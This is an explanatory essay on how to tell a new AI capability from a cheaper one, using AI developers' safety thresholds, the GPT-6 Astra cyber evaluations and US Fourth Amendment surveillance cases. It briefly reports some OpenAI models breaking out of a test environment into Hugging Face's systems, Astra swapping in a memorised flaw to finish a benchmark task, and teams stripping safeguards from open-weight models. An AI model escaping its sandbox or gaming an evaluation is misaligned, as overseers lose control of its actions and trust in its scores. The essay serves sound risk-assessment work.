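# When does an AI system create a new capability, and when does it only make an old one cheaper?

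## What separates a new capability from a cheaper one?

A new technology may let people do something they couldn't do before, or it may only let them do a familiar thing faster and for less money. People who assess the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on this distinction, because a model that lets someone build a weapon they could never have built alone poses a different problem from one that saves an expert a week's reading. American judges have faced a similar question since the 1920s, in cases about whether wiretaps, heat cameras and phone records merely sharpen a police officer's senses or give the state a new power.

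The line is hard to draw because the same price cut can give one user a new capability and only save another money. Suppose, with invented figures, that looking for a serious flaw in a well-defended computer system costs $1,000,000 per attempt, mostly in specialists' wages, and that an AI system reduces this to $10,000. A group with $50,000 could make no attempts before and can now make five. An organisation with $10 million could make ten and can now make 1,000. Someone studying the group would correctly report that it can now target systems it couldn't afford to target before, while someone studying the organisation would correctly report a hundredfold saving on work it could already do.

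A *cheaper capability* is an outcome that an actor could already achieve and can now achieve with less money, time or skill. The organisation in the example has gained this. A *newly reachable capability* is an outcome that some actors could already achieve and that another actor can now achieve for the first time, as the group with $50,000 can. A capability is *new in kind* when nobody could previously achieve the outcome with any practicable amount of money, time or skill. A single attempt is not new in kind for anybody in the example, since the organisation could always have paid for one.

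### What has to be fixed first

Whether a capability is new or only cheaper depends on the outcome, the actor, the budget, the scale and the required chance of success. A change in any of these can change the answer, even if the technology and its price stay the same.

Whether an AI system has created a new capability can depend on how the outcome is defined. Specialists have found serious flaws for decades, so a system that finds one has made an old capability cheaper, but finding one with no human expert involved may be new in kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its highest cybersecurity threshold partly by this lack of human involvement: the model must find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". Removing the experts does more than save their wages, because an attack that needs twenty specialists needs twenty people willing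 to take part, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. One can reasonably argue that removing this obstacle should count as part of the outcome.

The choice of actor matters just as much. If we ask only whether anybody could do the thing before, one rich organisation that could is enough to make the capability old, even if it is new to a small group. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, distinguishes four kinds of actor. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and well-resourced actors have money and computing power comparable to a developer's own. One group can also lower another's costs. For example, a professional team can pay to strip the safeguards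 from a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download for almost nothing.

When the price of an attempt falls from $1,000,000 to $10,000, it becomes newly affordable only to actors who have at least $10,000 but less than $1,000,000 to spend on it. Actors with less still can't afford it, and those with $1,000,000 or more could already afford it and now pay less. How much the price cut matters for safety therefore depends on how many people with harmful aims are in that range, which is a fact about the world rather than the AI system. Money is also only one constraint. A group with plenty of money but nobody who can do the work will benefit far more from a tool that replaces skill than from a discount.

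Scale can move a capability into the strongest category. A thousand attempts would once have cost $1 billion. If some government would have paid that, a thousand attempts are newly reachable for the $10 million organisation. If nobody would have paid it, they are new in kind, even though each individual attempt is familiar. This distinction depends on the word "practicable" in the definition, which leaves room for judgement because it was always physically possible to spend the billion.

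The required chance of success is the easiest of the five to overlook. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Budget | Attempts at $1,000,000 each | Chance of at least one success | Attempts at $10,000 each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 41% |
| $10 million | 10 | 65% | 1,000 | practically 100% |

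An actor who wants at least an even chance of success needs seven attempts. The organisation could already afford seven, so the price cut only saves it money, while the group still can't afford the $70,000 it would need. An actor who insists on a 95 percent chance needs 29 attempts. Those would once have cost the organisation $29 million, which it did not have, and now cost $290,000. The same tool therefore makes an existing capability cheaper for the organisation at one standard of reliability and puts a new one within its reach at another. These figures also assume that the attempts are independent. If every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a piece of knowledge that nobody in the group has, then five attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

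Developers' rules reflect some of this dependence. OpenAI, for example, calls a harm "net new" only in relation to a scale, an actor and a cost. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for experiments on people who use AI, takes a similar view. It recommends that a study's title name the population, the AI tool and the comparison condition, because readers cannot otherwise tell what a result applies to.

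### What the label decides in court

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Under the Amendment, a search is a government act that intrudes on a protected interest. If a police act counts as a search, officers generally need a warrant from a neutral magistrate, with exceptions chiefly for emergencies. The magistrate may issue a warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what the officers may search. If the act is not a search, the Amendment requires neither a warrant nor grounds for suspicion.

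The label therefore matters a great deal, although it does not settle everything. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that police investigating a credit union robbery had conducted a search when they obtained phone-location records from Google. The police had a warrant, and the justices left it to a lower court to decide whether it was good enough.

Early judges counted only a physical intrusion on private property as a search, so a wiretap outside the house was not one, however much the police overheard. The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening and recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded Katz passing on betting information. The government argued that no agent had entered the booth and that anyone could see the caller through its partly glass walls. The justices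 answered that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", and that Katz had shut the door to keep out "the uninvited ear", not to avoid being seen.

Justice Harlan, who agreed with the majority, stated the rule as the two-part test that later courts adopted. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Justice Black dissented, arguing that the Amendment's words did not support this meaning and that judges should not rewrite them to suit the times. Justice Gorsuch continued the criticism in *Chatrie*, where he agreed with the Supreme Court's result but not its reasons. He wrote that nobody knows whether the test is about the privacy people do expect or the privacy they ought to expect. The majority replied that the Court had applied *Katz* for some 60 years.

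The doubt matters for the question of cost because, if the test is about actual expectations, those expectations depend partly on what the police have been able to afford. A cheap new device can then defeat an expectation that rested only on the price of detectives. The majority in *Chatrie* recalled that long pursuit of a suspect used to be "difficult and costly", which points towards a legal test based on cost. The state in such cases resembles the organisation with $10 million more than the group with $50,000. It could always follow some people but not everyone, so the legal disputes tend to be about scale, while the disputes over AI are more often about whether people with few resources gain a capability.

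*Katz* also contained a large exception: the Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public". The Court developed this idea into the rule that people lose their expectation of privacy in what they hand to somebody else, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine*. The Court applied the rule to the cheques and deposit slips a customer had given to his bank in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the numbers a subscriber had dialled on his telephone in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It reasoned that the customer had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on.

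The Court has since refused to extend the third-party doctrine to phone-location records, first in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and then in *Chatrie*, because such records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers and people do not share them in any ordinary sense just by using their phones. Gorsuch would drop the doctrine altogether, since he doubts that most Americans regard their bank or medical records as open to the government. The doctrine resembles a common argument in AI policy, that a model does little harm by supplying what is already available elsewhere. Both are weakest where they infer that, because somebody already has the information, it makes no difference who else gets it.

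### What the label decides in AI safety

The large AI developers have published safety policies built around *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. They check whether a model has reached one by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI has two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at "Critical" poses a meaningful risk of a threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

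That distinction had practical effects in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI imposed stricter security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them, although it had not established that Astra had this capability.

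*Uplift* is the improvement in an actor's chance, speed or quality of success that comes from having the AI system. In the table above, the uplift in the chance of success is 41 percentage points for the small group and about 35 for the rich organisation. These figures are close even though one actor gained an ability and the other improved one it already had, so an uplift figure alone can't distinguish a new capability from a cheaper one. The term also has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares several uses. Researchers at RAND count any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has at times meant one model's improvement over another, with no human in the comparison.

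Any measure of uplift needs a *baseline*, the tools, people and models that assessors compare the new system with. In an experiment, the baseline is usually a control group with basic internet access but no AI tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that this comparison is becoming less clean. Search engines now have built-in AI, and participants in the control group can use commercial AI tools at home. Either would tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups, so a small result might mean that the model adds little or that the control group had some of the same help.

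*Marginal risk is* the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. It is broader than uplift because it depends not only on how much the model helps each person who misuses it, but also on how many people would misuse it and what obstacles they face. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes heightened marginal risk as more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools" such as search engines. Its examples include low-skilled people gaining the ability to build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before, and entirely new categories of risk. The Forum groups these together, although the first extends an existing capability to more people and the second is new in kind.

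Tse and colleagues consider marginal risk minimal if a model merely replicates capabilities "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". A capability must be both. At $1,000,000 an attempt, the task in the example was accessible to anyone with the money, but it was not cheap, so a developer could not meet this condition by arguing only that the task had been possible before.

The argument matters most when a developer decides whether to publish a model's *weights*, the numerical parameters it acquires in training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Tse and colleagues propose that developers sort such models into three zones by risk: full release for green, restricted or staged release for yellow, and no release for red. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or cut off a customer. Once it publishes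 the weights, it has none of these controls over other people's copies, and it cannot recall them if it turns out to have underestimated the marginal risk.

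## How do AI developers' safety rules define a new risk?

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI closely tracks an area of capability only if AI could cause a harm there that meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the AI system to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the abilities involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be "net new".

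OpenAI counts a harm as net new if people without the most advanced AI could not use existing tools to bring it about "as described". The description can include the scale of the harm, who causes it and how much money it takes to cause. OpenAI's example of existing tools is those available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

### When a lower price counts as new

Because cost is part of the description, a price cut can make a familiar harm net new. The invented AI system, for example, reduces the price of looking for a serious software flaw from $1,000,000 per attempt to $10,000. Leaving severity aside, an attempt is not net new in itself, because specialists could already make one, but an attempt for $10,000 is. So is an attempt by a group with only $50,000, and so are 1,000 attempts if nobody would have paid the $1 billion they used to cost. OpenAI's category is therefore much wider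 than capabilities that are new in kind. It also includes newly reachable capabilities, and even those that are only cheaper if the saving is part of the description.

Taken literally, the criterion sets no minimum price cut. A system that took one dollar off the cost of a million-dollar attack would make it possible "for $999,999", which it wasn't before. The severity requirement excludes such cases, because the harm at the new price still has to reach thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. One flaw found for $10,000 will seldom do that much damage, but a thousand flaws in hospitals and power grids might. The size of the price cut required therefore depends on what attackers would do with the savings. This threshold seems sensible, though it requires OpenAI to forecast attackers' behaviour rather than just compare two prices.

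OpenAI applies the criterion to areas of capability, not to individual models. It currently tracks three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. Once OpenAI tracks an area, it judges each model against that area's thresholds and doesn't have to ask again whether the model's help is net new. The lower biology threshold still repeats the comparison with the tools of 2021, but the cybersecurity thresholds don't specify a year or set of tools.

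### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". A harm can be net new even when it follows an existing pathway, because someone new may be able to take that pathway or more people may be able to afford it.

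| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of 2021's tools | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attack strategies from a high-level goal alone |
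| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI's biology threshold depends on who can do the work. Some states and specialists could already create known biological and chemical weapons, and the danger is that a novice now could too. This is a newly reachable capability, and OpenAI expects the resulting harm to be more frequent attacks by non-state groups. The cybersecurity threshold concerns the volume of attacks, and its 2025 wording mentions no particular actor. A model could therefore reach High by letting an experienced criminal gang run a hundred times as many attacks, even if it didn't help beginners.

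In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sorts cyber risk into three tiers, and the upper two reuse much of the High and Critical wording. But the middle tier also specifies who must benefit, requiring that a model provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A tool that helped only large, well-funded attackers would reach High under the 2025 policy but would not clearly reach this tier. The new document also covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's. A smaller saving for attackers could therefore matter under it.

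The Critical level only partly fits its description. A novel pathogen developed by an expert would be new in kind, and a cyberattack strategy that nobody had tried might be too. But a model also reaches Critical if it produces a known pathogen with no human involved, or if it does by itself what skilled security researchers already do. In AI self-improvement, a sustained fivefold speed-up is enough. People could already achieve these last three outcomes, given enough time and staff.

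There is a good argument for including changes of degree. OpenAI worries that faster AI research would produce new capabilities before anyone could identify the risks and respond. In cybersecurity, it fears that a single actor with a model that can break into almost any software could cause a catastrophe. A change of degree in what a model does can lead to consequences of a new kind, and a safety policy should be based on consequences. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell from the word "Critical" whether OpenAI has found a new kind of capability or a large improvement in an old one. The distinction matters because the required response is drastic. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical capability.

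### How other developers draw the line

OpenAI says its five criteria draw partly on Meta's safety framework, published in February 2025. Meta reserved its highest tier for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and placed a model that gave significant help without enabling the whole scenario one tier lower. Read strictly, this test is narrower than OpenAI's, because a model that only makes an attack cheaper would rarely be the only way to carry it out.

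Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons. It reached the higher one if it could substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, either by designing something novel or by greatly accelerating existing work. Anthropic thus counted either novelty or speed as enough for the higher threshold, and said so more openly than OpenAI does. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework instead used the additional harm expected at a severe scale when attackers have the model's help. Under that framework, a capability doesn't have to be new, and making an old attack easier counts if it adds enough harm. All three companies revise these policies often, so this comparison applies to the 2025 texts.

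The Frontier Model Forum describes heightened marginal risk as more than "a similarly effective alternative" to existing tools. Suppose a model does a specialist's task exactly as well as the specialist, for one percent of the fee. It is similarly effective per task but a hundred times as effective per dollar, and the Forum's description doesn't specify which comparison to make. OpenAI's definition avoids this ambiguity by including cost.

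### Why OpenAI designated Astra Critical

These definitions had their first real test in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. About three weeks later, on 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had become its first model to reach that threshold. By then the company had paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first limiting access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

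Part of the evidence came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. In ExploitBench, a model is given information about 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and tries to turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 percent. The table in noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, which the company had rated High.

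OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, warns that Astra may have remembered some of the answers behind its perfect score, because the flaws were public before its training ended. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to complete the attack. The scoring is also generous, because it counts the best of five attempts at each flaw and gives credit for partial progress.

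OpenAI therefore assembled a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5 percent, according to noze. Memory may not explain Astra's whole drop from 100 to 39 percent, since the new flaws may be harder and OpenAI describes the results in terms of complete attacks, not partial ones. Comparing the two models on the same new flaws is more informative, and Astra scored more than three times as high. Astra also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in its attacks.

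The evidence also included lower cost. On a test of working out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 99.2 percent of tasks within four attempts, against 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing about a quarter as many tokens, the fragments of text that models process and that developers generally charge for. Astra made this capability cheaper, at least for the tasks that both models could solve.

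The most important evidence came from longer trials under expert supervision. OpenAI's experts could only watch for safety problems and check the results, whereas in most security research with AI, a human chooses where to look, contributes ideas and steers the model away from dead ends. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and could divide the work among up to 64 subordinate agents. It produced a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

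These impressive results show that Astra can work without human guidance. They are weaker evidence that it can succeed against "many" well-defended critical systems, which the threshold also requires. OpenAI describes only two of its supervised trials, and it withholds the products' names because the flaws may not have been fixed. Extending the result from two systems to many depends on the benchmarks, outside tests and OpenAI's judgement.

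### What outside testers found

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports more mixed results. Its main test, FrontierCyber, consists of 226 challenges on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several unknown flaws that the older model had missed, including some in a widely used database system and a modern mobile phone. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

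That last finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. The two teams chose different targets and may have defined "hardened" differently. Irregular, for example, had switched off one of the browser's main protections and did not count the result as a complete compromise. Astra may also have had more time and computing power in OpenAI's trials. Irregular's difficulty ratings did not predict Astra's success very well, since it solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard but only 30 percent of those rated medium.

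Irregular also tested skills other than finding flaws. Astra's average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent in multi-stage operations, where a model has to plan and recover from mistakes. It rose only from 51 to 52 percent in tests of evading detection, which an attacker would need to do against a company with a competent security team.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could take over a whole network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the September model and its November successor. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had the network's security design reviewed, and deliberately left no route in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April 2026, the institute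 had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

The newer Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But no security staff were defending the simulated network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer should not expect the same help. These conditions are appropriate for testing what a model can do, but they make $50 a poor estimate of what an attack on a real company would cost.

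### Expert work without the experts

OpenAI, Irregular and the AI Security Institute all compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. To show that Astra can carry out attacks that no human team could, evaluators would want skilled teams to try the same targets with plenty of time and money, and fail. OpenAI and Irregular report no such comparison. Astra's discovery of previously unknown flaws doesn't show this either, because skilled people might have been able to find them too.

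OpenAI's own explanation supports this. It described Astra as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This closely follows the half of the Critical definition that concerns autonomous work, and the published evidence shows Astra doing expert work without experts. Novel attack strategies, the other half of the definition, would be better evidence of a new kind of capability, but OpenAI did not base the announcement on them.

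The comparison with the older model shows where the improvement was largest.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browser software | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitBench | Turn older known flaws into attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws in a wider range of software into attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Fresh set | Turn 20 recently published flaws into attacks | 11.5% | 39.0% |
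| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws, nearly all unknown | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Zero Energy | Take over a simulated company network | No runs | Every completed run |

The older model was nearly as good at finding flaws in browser software, but it fell much further behind when it had to find and exploit an unknown flaw or take over a network from start to finish. So if a smaller or older model receives the same code as a flagship model and spots the same flaw, the result shows only that recognising the flaw did not require the flagship. The smaller model might still be unable to build the attack, and if the testers had already picked out the relevant passage, they did much of the searching themselves. A fair replication would give both models the whole program and the same budget, and would count false alarms.

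An unrestricted model like Astra would therefore give a small group without browser specialists a capability it couldn't reach before, while a state agency that employs such specialists would mainly gain speed and volume. When OpenAI plans safeguards, it considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attack requires, both for well-resourced actors and for smaller operations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, describes AI as changing the "speed, scale, and economics of cybersecurity". That wording fits a very large reduction in the cost of an existing capability, even though OpenAI had placed Astra in its category for threats without precedent.

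Astra did not reach Critical in biology, where OpenAI used a different kind of test. OpenAI asked it to predict unpublished laboratory results, such as how changes to a protein would affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on that task, below the provisional threshold of 0.60, and also fell short on the other three current tests. OpenAI set these thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts and acknowledges that the right levels are hard to know. Still, predicting unpublished results is closer to the idea of a novel threat than repeating specialists' work is.

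OpenAI's biology tests at the High level include a human comparison. Twelve experts with doctorates answered questions about why laboratory procedures had gone wrong, and Astra scored 48 percent, above the experts' 80th percentile of 36 percent. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found mixed changes in biology and no distinct step up for the November model.

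### The promised rewrite

OpenAI has acknowledged that its framework needs to change. In July 2026, some of its models broke out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

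In August OpenAI promised changes to how it protects and monitors dangerous models, but none to its definition of a new risk. It does not appear to have published the new version of its safety rules by early December. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still divides its evaluations into High and Critical. A day later OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from research to release, which covers many of the same topics as the August promise.

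## When does a device only sharpen an officer's senses?

OpenAI wrote its definition of a new risk in advance and can revise it whenever it likes, but the US Supreme Court has had to judge new police equipment case by case, beginning with tools that did little more than help an officer see in the dark. In most of these cases, the justices asked whether the police could lawfully have learned the same thing without the device. If so, they treated the device as an aid to ordinary observation and ruled that using it was not a search, however much work it saved.

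### Watching what anyone could see

One night in February 1925, during Prohibition, a Coast Guard boatswain found a motorboat beside a schooner 24 miles off the Massachusetts coast. He turned his searchlight on the motorboat, which held three men and 71 cases of grain alcohol. In *United States v. Lee* (1927), the Supreme Court found no unconstitutional search. Justice Brandeis compared the searchlight to "a marine glass or a field glass" (binoculars). Nothing showed that the boatswain had looked below decks or under hatches, and as far as the justices knew, the liquor was on deck. The light let him see at night what he could have seen from the same place by day. The case is a limited precedent, though, because Brandeis also reasoned that any search of the boat was a lawful part of the arrest.

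The Court quoted the searchlight passage 56 years later in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). The device in that case was a beeper, a small radio transmitter that officers can track with a receiver. Minnesota officers suspected a former 3M employee of buying ingredients for illegal drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper in a five-gallon drum of chloroform and followed the drum by car after the suspect bought it. An accomplice who had taken over the drum began driving evasively, and the officers stopped watching him and also lost the signal. They picked it up again from a helicopter about an hour later, near a secluded cabin in Wisconsin. They watched the cabin on and off for three days, obtained a warrant and found a drug laboratory.

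Justice Rehnquist wrote for the Court that people driving on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements, since anyone can see where they go. He held that nothing in the Fourth Amendment stopped the police from "augmenting the sensory faculties bestowed upon them at birth". He admitted that these officers could not have found the drum by sight alone, but thought it enough that a police car could have followed it to the cabin. The beeper gave these officers a new capability, since they had lost their suspect, but the Court treated it as an easier way of doing something the police could already do.

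Knotts objected that this reasoning would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. Rehnquist replied that the Court had "never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality", but added that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever came about, there would be time enough to decide whether different principles applied. That reservation became important once phones began to record their owners' movements.

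### The same kind of beeper inside a house

A year later, in *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Court found that federal drug agents had conducted a search with much the same equipment. The agents had learned that three men were buying 50 gallons of ether to extract cocaine from imported clothing. They hid a beeper in one of the ten cans and tracked it for more than four months, through several houses and two storage facilities, to a rented house in Taos, New Mexico. The agents stayed back to avoid detection and used the beeper on two consecutive days to confirm that the can was still inside.

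Justice White wrote that an agent who slipped into the house without a warrant to check on the ether would have carried out an unreasonable search. Learning the same fact by radio without a warrant was also an unreasonable search. Even officers who had watched the can go in could not have seen from outside that it stayed there. In *Knotts*, by contrast, nothing indicated that the officers had used the signal to learn anything about the inside of the cabin.

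Whether using a device counts as a search can also depend on how precise the device is. At the second storage facility, the beeper showed only that the ether was somewhere in the building, and the agents found the right locker by walking through the public areas until they smelled the ether. White held that this was not a search of the locker, but would have been if the beeper had identified the locker.

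The government complained that agents cannot know in advance where a beeper will end up, so they would need a warrant every time. White did not think that needing more warrants was much of a reason not to require them. The defendants still lost their challenge to the evidence from Taos, because the agents' application for a search warrant contained enough evidence to justify the warrant without the readings from inside the house.

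### Looking down from the air

On 19 May 1986, the Court decided two cases about aerial surveillance, both by five votes to four. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police in Santa Clara had received an anonymous tip that a man was growing marijuana in his backyard, but two fences, one ten feet high, blocked the view. Two officers trained to recognise the plant flew over in a private plane at 1,000 feet. They could see marijuana eight to ten feet tall with the naked eye, and they photographed the area with an ordinary 35mm camera. The yard was part of the home's *curtilage*, the area immediately around a house, which the law protects much like the house itself. Chief Justice Burger still found that the officers had not conducted a search, because any member of the public flying there could have glanced down and seen the same plants.

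Justice Powell objected that airline passengers get at most a fleeting, anonymous glimpse of the yards below. He pointed out that many people fence their yards but few build roofs over them. His objection is strong because a trained officer circling a particular address was far more likely to spot a 15-by-25-foot marijuana plot than a passenger was, even though a passenger could in theory have seen it.

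The other case, *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), involved a more powerful device. When Dow refused a second inspection of power plants at its 2,000-acre chemical works in Michigan, the Environmental Protection Agency hired a commercial photographer instead of seeking a warrant. He used a precision mapping camera fixed to the floor of his aircraft. The camera captured the layout of the buildings and equipment from as low as 1,200 feet. When magnified, the photographs showed wires half an inch thick.

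Burger gave several reasons for finding no search. The open spaces between factory buildings were more like fields than a family's yard. The pictures showed no identifiable faces or secret documents, and the wires were visible only because they stood out against a white background. The camera was a conventional commercial one, and anyone with a plane and an aerial camera could have taken similar photographs. But he accepted that the government might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment "not generally available to the public", such as satellites, and that a device that could record conversations through walls would raise far more serious questions.

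Powell, dissenting on this point too, replied that members of the public were unlikely to buy a $22,000 camera. Dow had spent at least $3.25 million a year on security, and roofing one of its open-air plants would have cost about $15 million, nearly 700 times the price of the camera. He warned that if the law depended on the method of surveillance, privacy would be at risk as new technology spread.

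Three years later, in *Florida v. Riley* (1989), a sheriff's officer circled a greenhouse in a helicopter at 400 feet and saw what he took to be marijuana through openings in the roof and sides. Four justices thought *Ciraolo* settled the case. They noted that nothing in the record suggested helicopters were rare at that height. The officer had seen no intimate details of home life, and the helicopter had caused no undue noise, wind or dust. Justice O'Connor cast the fifth vote but thought her colleagues relied too heavily on air-safety rules. She would have asked how regularly the public actually flies at 400 feet.

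Brandeis, in the searchlight case, and later Rehnquist had asked what an officer could observe from a place where he was entitled to be. By 1989, the justices were also asking what ordinary people could observe with their own machines, so police could be allowed to observe more whenever the public acquired better equipment.

### What the heat camera revealed

The best-known test for such devices comes from *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). A federal agent suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers typically use high-intensity lamps, which give off a lot of heat. Early one morning in January 1992, the agent and a colleague scanned the building from the street with a thermal imager, which detects infrared radiation that people cannot see and shows hot areas in white and cool ones in black.

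The scan took a few minutes. It showed that the garage roof and one side wall of Kyllo's home were hotter than the rest of it, and that the home was substantially warmer than its neighbours. A magistrate issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and utility bills, and agents found more than 100 marijuana plants.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that the scan was a search. Justice Scalia's rule covers *sense-enhancing technology*, meaning devices that let the police perceive more than their unaided senses would. The police conduct a search when they use such a device to obtain any information about the interior of a home that they could not otherwise have obtained without physically entering a protected area. Scalia added that this holds "at least where" the device is "not in general public use".

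The thermal imager met each part of this rule. It made invisible radiation visible and revealed how warm some parts of Kyllo's home were compared with others. Nobody standing outside that night could have learned this without such a device. Scalia was also confident that thermal imaging was not yet routine. He said the rule would preserve the degree of privacy from government that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. The Court sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the tips and utility bills justified the warrant without the scan.

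The comparison with physical entry follows *Karo* but is harder to reconcile with *Knotts*. The dissenters in *Kyllo* pointed out that a passer-by might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof. Scalia answered that the police might learn how many people live in a house by watching it for a year, but this would not entitle them to break in and count. In *Knotts*, however, the Court had approved the beeper because the police could have learned the same facts in another way. The best explanation is that the justices accept this reasoning more readily for movements on public roads than for facts about the inside of a home.

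### Why a crude image was enough

The trial judge had found that the imager produced only a "crude visual image". It could not see through walls or windows, and it showed no people or activity. One of the images that Kyllo's own expert submitted shows only the outline of the house.

Scalia's main answer was that every detail of a home is intimate, because the whole interior is protected. An officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The Supreme Court applied the same principle to phone-location records in *Chatrie*, saying that protection does not depend on the quality or quantity of the information.

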